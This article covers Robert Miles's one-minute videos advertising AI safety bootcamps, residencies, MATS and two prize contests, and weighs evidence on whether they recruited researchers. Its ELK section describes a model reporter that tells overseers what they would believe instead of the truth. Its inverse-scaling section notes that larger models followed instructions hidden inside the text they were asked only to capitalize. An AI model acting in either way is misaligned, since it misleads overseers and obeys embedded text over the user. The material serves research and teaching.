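# Robert Miles's short videos promoting AI safety programs and prizes

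## Robert Miles's channel and its recruitment videos

Robert Miles is a science communicator who makes videos about AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. His main subject is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Around 2022, he also used his YouTube channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, to advertise ways for newcomers to start doing alignment research. In a handful of videos of about a minute each, he promoted a bootcamp, a residency, a mentorship program and two prize contests.

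People in AI safety call this kind of work field-building. It increases the number and skill of the people in a research field, while others do the research. Examples include bootcamps and prizes that get outsiders to spend a few weekends on an open problem. An advertisement for a bootcamp or prize contributes less directly, and its value depends on what happens to the people who respond.

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and made his first videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. The AGI Show, a podcast that interviewed him in November 2023, traces his concern about AI to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the notes for the interview, released the following March as *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* (2024), his own channel had 145,000 subscribers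 and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. The channel covers technical arguments such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as avoiding being switched off. His explanatory videos are fairly long. In a July 2025 YouTube listing for *Robert Miles AI Safety*, "Intro to AI Safety, Remastered" runs for 18 minutes and "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety" for more than 16.

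### Why he chose video

Miles explained why he makes videos to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). He argued that people who pick up an argument from a video or a thread often credit the book behind it, because the book has more status. This makes books and papers look more influential than they are, and videos less. Miles concluded that researchers neglect YouTube, and that anyone who takes it up has to accept some loss of standing. He offered no data for this, and the argument leaves open whether people who meet an idea on YouTube act on it.

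He also thought that communicators overestimate how much they have to simplify, and blamed advertising for much of the poor science on television, since advertisers pay for little besides the number of viewers. His own funding came from Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, and from a grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's long-term future. He told Greenberg that he didn't rely on YouTube for income and treated it as free hosting. This let him publish irregularly and throw away half-finished work. He saw no reason to make a video on a subject if he would recommend somebody else's.

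Little of this reasoning applies to a one-minute notice about a bootcamp, which has no room for the detailed explanation Miles valued. The short videos make more sense as a response to another problem he raised in the same conversation. He said the channel was doing well, but "there aren't really obvious places to go from there." Viewers who might have wanted to do more found nothing to do and went on with their lives.

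His first remedy was a chat server on Discord, which in May 2021 had about a hundred members, all of them Patreon supporters. A bot called Stampy collected questions from the comments under his videos and posted them to the server. Members discussed each question and drafted a reply, and others endorsed the draft by putting a "stamp" on it. Once a draft had enough stamps, Stampy posted it on YouTube. The stamps carried different weights: a member whose own replies had earned many stamps had more say over other people's. That makes the scores depend on one another, so Miles's software solved for all of them at once as a system of linear equations, with his own score fixed at one to anchor the rest. (Greenberg compared it to PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them.)

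People on the server practiced explaining alignment, and some members started projects together. The server could not provide a salary, a supervisor or a course of study, but by 2022 several organizations were offering some of these and needed applicants.

### The recruitment Shorts

A Short is a vertical YouTube video that appears in a scrolling feed and, in 2022, could last about a minute. Viewers usually choose Miles's longer videos, such as an 18-minute introduction to AI safety, after seeing the title. The feed shows one Short after another, so a Short can reach people who weren't looking for the subject, but they can swipe it away within a second or two. A minute is enough to name an opportunity and tell people where to apply, but it leaves very little time to explain why anyone should care.

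These videos are poorly documented. Of the programs, only MATS has organizers who are known to have mentioned Miles's advertising in writing. For the others, the title, upload date, exact wording and view count of the Short are unconfirmed. It is also unknown whether any organizer paid Miles for a video. There is firm evidence of what each program asked prospective participants to do, and by when.

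The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, ran the contest with the earliest deadline in 2022. It was on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC invited ideas for training a model to answer honestly when a question is straightforward and the model knows the answer. For every training strategy ARC had thought of, its researchers could describe a case in which the model would give a plainly bad answer despite knowing better, so entrants had to find something ARC had missed. ARC planned to take entries until the end of January, according to the version of *Prizes for ELK proposals* on the forum LessWrong, but later moved the deadline to 15 February, the date given in its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Viewers could enter without anyone's permission, but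 they had to absorb a technical report and have an original idea about it within weeks.

Next came the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a course that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California, held twice. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* gave 15 November 2021 as the application deadline for the first round, in January 2022. The second was due to start around 15 August 2022, and *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment* gave 27 May as the deadline. If Miles's Short dates from 2022, it can only have recruited for the second round. Redwood expected to have about 40 places and offered to pay for housing, travel and food, and to help with visas.

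Entering the Inverse Scaling Prize required much less disruption. Larger language models do better than smaller ones on most tasks, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to predict. Inverse scaling is the exception, when models do worse on a task as they get larger. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, which lists Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez as contacts, offered a $100,000 grand prize and another $150,000 in smaller prizes for important examples. The first round closed in late August 2022 and the second in late October. This was probably the easiest of the offers to describe in a minute, because a viewer can grasp the puzzle without knowing anything about alignment and the grand prize is a large round number.

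Redwood's other program was REMIX, a paid residency in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Applying for this temporary research position was a bigger commitment than entering a contest, and most people who came across the Short for REMIX would never have heard of the specialty. The Short's date is unconfirmed.

The record is better for MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors and was called SERI MATS until 2023. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* reports that the organizers advertised the summer 2023 cohort more widely, with a post on Twitter and a "shout-out" on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, even though they expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat. It doesn't describe the shout-out's format, but a clip that also ran on TikTok was very likely a short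 vertical video. The call for applications, *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, set a deadline of 7 May 2023 and listed 15 mentors, including Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger and Victoria Krakovna. These names mean a good deal to people already in the field but probably meant nothing to someone who arrived from TikTok, so the video would have had to give that person a reason to apply.

### From a view to a research career

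A recruitment Short adds a researcher only if several steps succeed. The feed has to show the video to someone who could plausibly do the work. That person has to watch long enough to understand the offer, leave the feed to follow a link even though the feed encourages them to keep scrolling, and apply before the deadline. The organizers then have to accept them, and after the program ends they have to find a way to keep doing research.

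Because each step keeps only a fraction of the people who reached the one before, the fractions multiply:

researchers added = viewers × share who follow the link × share of those who apply × share of those who win a place × share of those who stay in research × share of those who would not have applied without the video

Even a large audience may produce few new researchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people watch a Short, one in a thousand follows the link, one in ten of those applies, and one in ten applicants wins a place, so the video fills one place. If half the people who win places stay in research, and half of those would have applied anyway after hearing about the program from a friend or a forum, the video has added a quarter of a researcher on average. Making any of the first three shares ten times larger would help as much as ten times the views. A Short that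 reaches fewer people can therefore do more good than a popular one if more of its viewers are programmers or students looking for a way into the field.

The last term in the formula concerns what field-builders call counterfactual applicants, people who would not have applied without the video. It is the hardest term to measure, since nobody observes what an applicant would otherwise have done. In programs with a fixed number of places, these applicants may also displace others. If Redwood had room for 40 people and would have filled the course regardless, a participant who came from a Short took a seat that somebody else would have had. The field then gains the difference between the two participants, which may be large or close to nothing. Contests mostly avoid this problem because one good entry does not exclude another, although entrants may still compete for limited prize money.

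YouTube can keep showing a Short long after applications have closed, when viewers can no longer apply. After the deadline for the summer 2023 MATS cohort, a reader of the announcement asked whether it was still possible to apply. The organizers said no, but that they hoped to open a winter cohort soon. MATS had a partial fix for latecomers, an interest form that took about a minute and signed people up for reminders of later deadlines, but this wouldn't help with a one-off contest, which has no later round.

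### Later recruitment work

Around May 2025 Miles published "AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)", which at 23 minutes and 42 seconds is longer than many of his explanatory videos. There is no program or closing date in the title, so the video can stay useful for longer than an announcement with a single deadline. Someone who watches 23 minutes of career advice has also shown much more interest than someone who finishes a Short.

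More recently, Miles has helped train other communicators. The Frame Fellowship, a residential program in San Francisco for people who make videos and other content about AI safety, chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for its first cohort, which ran from January to March 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, written by one of the program's founders, lists Miles among the mentors and says the program was looking for "the next Rob Miles." It is unclear how much mentoring he did, but the same account says mentors in that cohort mostly gave one-off sessions. The fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, with an estimated seven million views.

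A second program for creators focused on short video. In July 2026 nearly 60 people moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, a report by the AI publication Transformer, does not mention Miles, but the approach it describes had moved far from his one-minute notices. Fellows lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The organizers told them they did not have to talk about AI. They hoped to find creators who would build their own audiences and might take up the subject in their own time. One fellow's TikTok correcting misinformation about data centers' water use drew more than six million views, but most fellows had no viral video. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored there, doubted that the program could reach anyone who did not already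 agree with its founders. One organizer, who goes by keltan, proposed the more modest test of whether the month would yield more views per dollar than buying advertisements.

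## The training programs and prizes that the videos advertised

People could enter the two prize contests from home in their spare time. The bootcamp, the residency and MATS took weeks or months, mostly in Berkeley, and applicants had to pass a selection process.

### Redwood's bootcamp and residency

MLAB taught people to build and take apart the kind of AI systems that alignment researchers study. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. Redwood Research described the first round in its call for the second. Participants began with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. They wrote their own version of an image-recognition network and of parts of PyTorch itself, including backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters to reduce its errors. In the second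 week they rebuilt two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. The third week covered training across several processors and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth was for optional projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

The main curriculum contained little about alignment, which surprised some participants. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris defended the curriculum because he thought alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people may as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later.

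Redwood wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, and expected half of them to be students. It also strongly favored people who hoped to work on alignment or on other causes within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most people scrolling past a Short would not have fit that description, though someone who had followed Miles for years might have.

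The January 2022 round had 28 participants. Redwood hired three of them, made an offer to a fourth, and also hired three of the teaching assistants. Four offers is a lot, given that about two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start a job right away. But Redwood had far more applicants than places, so it could pick people who were already promising, and some of them might have found such work without the course. There is less evidence about the August round, which a 2022 Short could have helped to fill. Its participants rated their likelihood of recommending the bootcamp at 9.2 out of 10 on average, but it is unclear how many went into alignment research.

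Redwood Research later said it had no plans for a third round, though people could ask for access to the curriculum. At least one reader of the 2022 announcement was thinking of running an unofficial version in Finland.

REMIX was meant to produce research as well as train people. Redwood Research described it as a coordinated effort to explain how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, produce particular behaviors. Participants would test their explanations with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had developed. Roughly, this means replacing the parts of a network's internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behavior changes. If it does, the explanation is wrong, but the method can't confirm that an explanation is right.

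Redwood had already seen that such explanations could be hard to get right. Its researchers had found the part of the smallest GPT-2 model that seemed to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. When they removed that part's influence, the model still did the task almost as well, because other parts changed their behavior to compensate.

Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no background in interpretability. Redwood was keen on people who had done experiments in any field, including biology and economics. The size of the stipend is unconfirmed. The extended deadline was 13 November 2022, and Redwood expected most participants to come in January. Redwood also hoped to find people to hire and to practice running a large collaborative project. It is unclear how many people took part or how many of their explanations anyone has built on.

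### MATS

Experienced researchers' time is the scarce resource at MATS. Applicants choose a mentor, answer the mentor's questions and, if accepted, work on the mentor's line of research. Miles's shout-out advertised the summer 2023 cohort, whose members trained online in June and then did research until the start of September, most of them in Berkeley. Some continued for a few more months, mainly in London. Participants in earlier cohorts received about $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the research.

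The program had 461 applicants and accepted 69, about 15%, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who helped to run it. Of those accepted, 60 went on to the research phase. The cohort had 15 mentors, one of whom took nobody because no application met their standards. The organizers said they would rather reject a strong candidate than admit a weak one, because every scholar takes up part of a mentor's week.

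Scholars gave an average of 8.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend MATS, and mentors gave 94% of scholars at least 7 out of 10 when asked how much they wanted the research to continue. But the organizers concluded that some scholars were unlikely ever to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and decided to filter more strictly. Many scholars also had other plans, so some of what they achieved afterwards would have happened without MATS. In a survey that allowed more than one answer, half said they might otherwise have done independent research that summer, and 46% said they might have studied on their own.

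MATS has since added tracks for people who want to found organizations and for work on biological risks from AI. Its autumn 2026 fellowship, which ran in Berkeley and London until 4 December, paid $5,000 a month and provided another $8,000 a month for computing. In its call for applications, MATS said it had supported more than 500 researchers. It also reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. MATS published these figures to recruit applicants, without explaining there how it arrived at them, and they cover only people who had already passed a highly selective admissions process. Still, they suggest that people who win a place usually stay in the field, so a Short promoting MATS would lose most of its viewers before they won a place.

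### The ELK prize

ARC explains ELK with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's doors, traps and robot arms, and can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. A person watches the predicted video and approves the plan if the diamond is still there at the end. But a thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it. The person would still see a diamond in the video, but the AI may well have worked out that the screen is there, because it has to model the room to predict the video.

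Suppose the researchers add a component, called a reporter, that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. An honest reporter, which translates what the AI knows, will do well in training. A reporter that ARC calls the human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe, will also do well.

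Training can't separate the two reporters because a person supplies the labels, so a reporter is penalized only when its answer differs from the one that person would give. The researchers use only cases they understand, where the person's answer is the true one, and both reporters get a penalty of zero. The reporters disagree only when the person's answer would differ from the truth, as with the screen, and in those cases the person gives the wrong label or has none to give. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that the AI then has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they already believe.

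The obvious fixes all have problems. Adding cameras only gives the thief more cameras to fool. If better-informed people supply the labels, the reporter can learn to imitate those people, including their remaining mistakes. Researchers could also penalize complicated reporters, in the hope that imitating a whole person is more complicated than translating the AI's picture of the world. However, if that picture is much larger than a human's and divides things up differently, translating it could be more complicated, and the penalty would favor the human simulator.

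ARC works on the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a situation in which it fails. The contest invited outsiders to propose strategies. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK. Under ARC's rules, it qualified for $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described. An idea that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if finding a counterexample to it took a new insight. The requirements could also become stricter during the contest, because ARC sometimes posted a counterexample to a popular idea, which later entries then had to handle.

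The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated a first batch of 30 proposals from 25 people, submitted before 14 January 2022, and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. By the end, it had received 197 proposals and given 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC's researchers. Several contained tricks or counterexamples new to them, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

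The contest had modest results as a search for a solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a paper on a different open problem that it called central to its approach to ELK, which was how to formalize the presumption that things are independent of each other. But ARC had also wanted to help people understand ELK well enough to start contributing. Many entrants arrived at ideas ARC had already had, which is encouraging by that standard because they had to follow much of the same reasoning to get there.

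### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Contestants in the Inverse Scaling Prize submitted at least 300 examples of a task that larger language models do worse than smaller ones, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organizers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3.

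One winning entry, NeQA, tests whether models handle the word "not" correctly. Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang took ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserted "not" after "is," which reverses the correct answer. One question becomes "A beagle is not a type of," with the options "dog" and "pigeon." *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that small models scored about 50%, about what guessing would give, and many larger ones did worse. These larger models could probably identify a beagle as a dog but answered as if the "not" were missing.

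A little algebra shows how knowing more can lower a score. Suppose a model knows the relevant fact for a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. When it knows the fact, it takes account of the "not" with probability n. Then:

accuracy = (1 − k)/2 + kn = 1/2 + k(n − 1/2)

If a model notices the negation less than half the time (n below one-half), every increase in the share of facts it knows (k) lowers its score. A model that knows 80% of the facts and never notices the negation gets 10% right. If it notices the negation nine times out of ten, it gets 82%. A task like this can therefore show inverse scaling for a while and then recover once models are good enough to read the question properly.

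McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the failures they collected:

- A model can confuse the task with an easier one that resembles it, as with the beagle.
- Memorized text can override an instruction. The prompt for one task asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow." Larger models tended to prefer "fonder."
- Models can imitate mistakes in their training text. Given that John has a dog if he has a pet, and that he has no dog, larger models tended to deny that he has no pet. (The correct answer to every question in this dataset was "yes," so a model with a slight leaning toward "no" could get nearly all of them wrong.)
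- Correct examples in a prompt can suggest the wrong rule. In hindsight neglect, the prompt contains ten bets in which good bets win and bad bets lose. Then somebody wins $5 on a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50. The bet loses $46.70 on average, but larger models tended to approve of it because it had paid off.

The organizers initially counted 43 submissions in the first round and more than 80 unique submissions overall. McKenzie and colleagues give higher figures, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes. Many tasks showed inverse scaling, but the entrants had not argued convincingly enough that the failures would have serious real-world consequences.

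Some of the trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four. GPT-4 also got the hindsight neglect task completely right, after accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5.

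Contestants had looked for things GPT-3 got wrong, so some of them probably found tasks on which models were at the bottom of a U-shaped curve. But a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a model has mastered the task. McKenzie and colleagues noted that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including NeQA, large PaLM models still did worse than small ones. On the memorized quotes, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On a task that required models to capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, performance improved with size until models became capable enough to follow the instructions, and then it got worse.

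People also disagreed about how the winning tasks related to alignment. Some readers thought the first four winners showed gaps in ability that larger models would close, and didn't test whether a model's aims were wrong. One of the organizers replied that large models surely have some understanding of negation, so the interesting question is why it didn't show in their answers, which is close to the worry behind ELK.

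Later research has mostly studied other kinds of scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied how long a model reasons before it answers. On nine of the prize tasks, longer reasoning mostly helped Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini or made little difference. But the group, which included the prize organizer Ethan Perez, also built new tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one, the model is told it has an apple and an orange, is given irrelevant statements about probability, and then has to count the fruit. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned very little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer.

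Larger models occasionally do worse on ordinary tests too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports this on 7.7% of benchmark problems. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models that handle both images and text, comparing larger and smaller models from the same family on each type of question. The smaller model did clearly better in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or under 4%. Some of these results will be due to chance, since only 133 pass the usual test of statistical significance, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Where they found the effect, accuracy usually fluctuated with size rather than falling steadily. The effect found through the prize seems to be real but inconsistent, and a poor guide to how the next, larger model will perform.

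### What a newcomer needed

ELK had the fewest formal requirements. Entrants could email a rough outline, and ARC's researchers tried to tell them whether it might qualify. One person who had never written machine-learning code or read a textbook on it spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem and came up with proposals that would have won $15,000. That person was ineligible for the prize, though, and may have known ARC better than most of Miles's viewers.

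The Inverse Scaling Prize required more practical work. Zhou and Zhang generated the NeQA dataset with a simple rule, but entrants still had to test models and argue that the failure was important. First-round entrants received feedback and could improve their datasets for the second round.

About 28% of ELK proposals won money, compared with 11% to 14% of entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize, depending on which count is right. MATS accepted 15% of its applicants. These rates don't apply to everyone who saw a Short, because the people who finished an application or entry were unusually motivated.

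The training programs gave successful applicants much more, including colleagues, supervision and sometimes a job, but they could exclude people for reasons unrelated to talent. Redwood helped MLAB participants get visas but couldn't promise the same for REMIX, because residents would be doing paid research. A junior software developer on the East Coast of the United States, who spent much of their free time on AI, complained that no employer would give them a couple of months off to join REMIX. Another reader replied that software companies are often willing to grant leave and suggested asking. A viewer who couldn't get leave could still have entered one of the contests.

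## Evidence that the videos brought people into research

Of the organizers whose programs Miles advertised, only MATS seems to have commented on how well the advertising worked, and it did so before the results could be known. MATS's Ryan Kidd published *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* on 4 May 2023, three days before the deadline for the summer cohort. In a comment on the post, while applications were still open, the organizers said they had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants" from Twitter or from Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels.

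Some people apply at the last minute, and a video can matter without bringing in a huge number of applicants. MATS accepted about 15% of its applicants, so if Miles's viewers had been accepted at the same rate, seven applications from them would have filled about one place. The organizers expected the viewers' rate to be somewhat lower.

MATS promised updated statistics once applications closed. Rocket and colleagues later reported the total number of applicants but not how those applicants had heard of the program. The total alone can't show whether the videos brought people in, because MATS was also advertising on Twitter and to AI safety student groups, and interest in AI was rising at the time.

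MATS did ask that question of people who filled in its interest form that summer, and 381 answered. It concluded that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Kidd later listed the main sources of applicants in another round, with personal recommendations first, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong, the careers organization 80,000 Hours and student groups. YouTube wasn't on the list, but there is no record of Miles advertising that round. No comparable figures have turned up for Redwood's programs or the two prizes.

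Any applicant who came through Miles's videos and won a place would probably have displaced someone else, because limited funding and mentor time capped the size of the cohort. The exception was the mentor who took nobody. A strong applicant from TikTok could have joined that mentor without displacing anyone.

### The worry about dilution

MATS mentioned the shout-out during an argument about whether programs like it should recruit so widely. Critics feared that the field would end up with more aspiring researchers than jobs, that some recruits would go on to make AI more powerful, and that too many newcomers would hold naive views or defer to their mentors. *AI safety undervalues founders* mentions an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field's quality. It adds that the leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently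 without worrying about dilution. But companies can train and dismiss the people they hire, and a loose community of researchers can't easily do either.

Kidd replied to the concern about jobs that three alumni had started teams or organizations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. He answered the concern about making AI more powerful by pointing out that the typical scholar was a graduate student in a technical subject who would probably have gone into AI anyway. He also thought that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more typical researchers working on AI's capabilities, because much capabilities work is unimportant and safety has more easy problems left. He reached this ratio by judgment rather than calculation, though a later survey found that only 1.4% of alumni were working on capabilities.

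To discourage deference, MATS required scholars to write a research plan explaining which danger they were addressing and how their project would help. One reader thought this was partly backwards and that newcomers should defer more at first, because much of the dilution happens when they learn from one another instead of from experienced people. This is a problem for recruitment by video, which can increase the number of applicants in a day but doesn't add mentors. MATS agreed that mentors were essential and said it generally hadn't accepted scholars without one.

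Another reader thought the worry about encouraging AI hype was obsolete, since by 2023 everyone knew that AI was the place to go for money or status. MATS mostly agreed, and said this was a large part of why it had turned to Twitter and Miles. It still wanted to screen out people attracted by mentors from leading AI companies who didn't care about the risks, because they might take the place of somebody who did. It also paid much less than the median scholar could earn in an industry internship, which it considered a useful deterrent.

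I think the screening is a good answer for MATS itself, because a weak applicant takes some of a mentor's reading time but doesn't join the cohort. It is less of an answer for viewers who never apply and go straight to the field's forums, where nobody screens them.

Oliver Habryka, one of Miles's funders, had considered the same risk. When explaining a $60,000 grant to Miles from the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), he put at least a 5% probability on growth being bad for the field at that time. He supported the grant anyway, partly because he trusted Miles to change course if this kind of outreach proved harmful.

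### Two surveys

The best evidence that Miles's audience would do more than watch his videos comes from early 2021, before the recruitment Shorts. AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people start careers in the field, ran a survey about what was holding them back and shared it as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organizer later estimated that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. At least 120 people answered the question about what would help them, so around 60 respondents may have come from his audience.

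The organizer based the estimate on when the responses came in, presumably because responses jumped after Miles shared the survey. That is reasonable evidence, but the estimate would also include anyone who found the survey somewhere else at the same time. It is unclear whether Miles shared it in a video, on Discord or elsewhere. Filling in a survey also takes much less commitment than applying for a residency.

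The answers do support Miles's view that interested viewers had trouble finding a next step. In AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, people ask how to get into the field, where to find job advertisements and how to do research with someone more experienced. The organizer recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed. Even at the low end, a one-minute video could have told one in five respondents about that help.

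A video couldn't have helped with some other obstacles. AI Safety Support told respondents that internships were usually very competitive and that junior researchers generally didn't get job security.

A later survey is less encouraging about Miles's influence. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a large funder then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by one of its staff, reports the results for 329 of them, who each listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing any suggestions. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 37 people named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The published list of common answers includes influences that only five people named, but it does not include Miles.

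Some respondents may have named him, since the list isn't complete. The question also favors the most recent influence. Someone who learned about alignment from Miles at 17 and joined a student group at 19 could reasonably credit the group. But if his videos had often decided people's careers, he should have been on the list.

Of the programs he advertised, seven people named MLAB or REMIX and six named SERI MATS. The article also describes two people who came to Redwood's programs after making personal contacts. One met someone at a retreat who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at the bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The other attended a weekly discussion of catastrophic risks in a Harvard dining hall before he joined REMIX. The funder chose these stories to show the value of field-building, so they may not be typical.

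### What people in the field remember

People in AI safety often say that Miles brought others into the field. The AGI Show's notes for *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles* say he has educated thousands of people, many of whom now work in the field, but give no source. In 2020, Habryka wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people who had discovered alignment in the previous year found it through Miles's channel. He was guessing from view counts, which had risen about fivefold since an earlier grant, and said he was very unsure how much engagement they represented.

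While working on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch argued with a colleague about whether the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counted as an AI safety YouTuber. Over three days, he asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best, changing the wording as he went. He met about 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday, and messaged the other four, who were acquaintances in AI safety.

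Everyone Abramovitch asked named Miles first. Three people told him that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, although the article says "at least partially" because of them. He was surprised, since other channels had far more views. He gave Miles's audience a high weight in his formula for comparing the cost-effectiveness of channels.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short videos about AI safety, objected that the question favored Miles. By Trazzi's account, Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and for about eight years practically the only one, if that means a person talking to the camera about the subject. He is also one of the few whose face viewers see. People asked for an AI safety YouTuber would naturally think of him, whether or not he had influenced them much. (Trazzi had a stake in this, because the same formula had given his own videos a low score.)

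He also questioned using the poll to judge the quality of Miles's audience. If everyone in a room full of promising people has watched Miles, it doesn't follow that most people who watch Miles are promising. In a hypothetical city, all 1,000 people who could do alignment research have seen his videos, and so have 99,000 others. A poll of the 1,000 would find that all of them know him, but they would make up only 1% of his local audience.

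Abramovitch replied that people had mentioned plenty of other creators, including some he hadn't heard of, but that the agreement on Miles was still striking. He conceded that his sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety. But he thought Miles's audience deserved a high rating regardless of his sample, because many of the viewers came from Computerphile, whose audience he described as largely young people who enjoy hard technical problems in their spare time. Trazzi accepted that 50 people naming Miles first was important data.

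I find the three career changes more informative than the unanimous first answer because they describe what people did with their lives, not just whether they recognized a name. But three out of 50 is a small number. Even if Abramovitch had picked the 50 at random from everyone who goes to such gatherings, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. People who watched Miles and went into another career were also less likely to be in the room. And the answers were about his videos in general, most of which are much longer than a Short.

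### A LinkedIn post with better records

A 2026 recruitment post gives some idea of what the missing numbers for the Shorts might look like. On 22 May, a former Google employee who organizes an effective altruism group in San Francisco published a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, urging technology workers who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, paid to promote the post for 12 days.

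LinkedIn showed the post 118,000 times. Within a day, 27 people had booked calls with the organizer, who then replaced the booking page with an intake form that 13 people filled in. Those 40 responses amount to about one for every 3,000 times the post was shown, or one for every 55 views of the article itself, which had only about 2,200. It isn't clear whether viewing a Short is more like being shown the post or viewing the article.

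Many of the 40 then dropped out. After 12 days, the organizer had spoken to only about 11 of the 27 because of cancellations, missed appointments and calls still to come. Several callers needed an explanation of what AI safety was, although the organizer had expected people who were already convinced and wanted to know what to do. By the end of those 12 days, three people had applied to BlueDot and four had applied for jobs listed by 80,000 Hours. By July, one mid-career professional had won a place in a security residency.

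A Short might do better or worse than this. The post addressed people who needed work and offered a conversation with a sympathetic person, which is easier to accept than a place on a competitive program. But Miles's audience already knew him, and many of them already understood the problem.

### Who would have applied anyway

BlueDot counted five course applications that credited the LinkedIn post. No such count has turned up for any of Miles's Shorts, but even this wouldn't give the number of counterfactual applicants, which is:

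counterfactual applicants = applicants who credit the video − those among them who would have applied anyway + those who applied because of it but credit something else

Suppose 20 applicants say they came from a Short, but 12 of them would otherwise have heard about the program from a friend in time to apply. Five other applicants say they came from a forum post, which they read only because the Short had made them curious. The Short is then responsible for 20 − 12 + 5 = 13 applications, although the application form would show 20.

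The same difficulty applies to the three people in Abramovitch's poll. They may be right that Miles's videos led them into AI safety, but people who enjoy long videos about alignment might well have found the subject another way a year later.

The training programs haven't solved this problem for their own participants either. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, looked at 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. She noted that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have participated without a stipend, and argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. She added that even when a program changes someone's career, the field gains little if an equally good person would otherwise have got the job.

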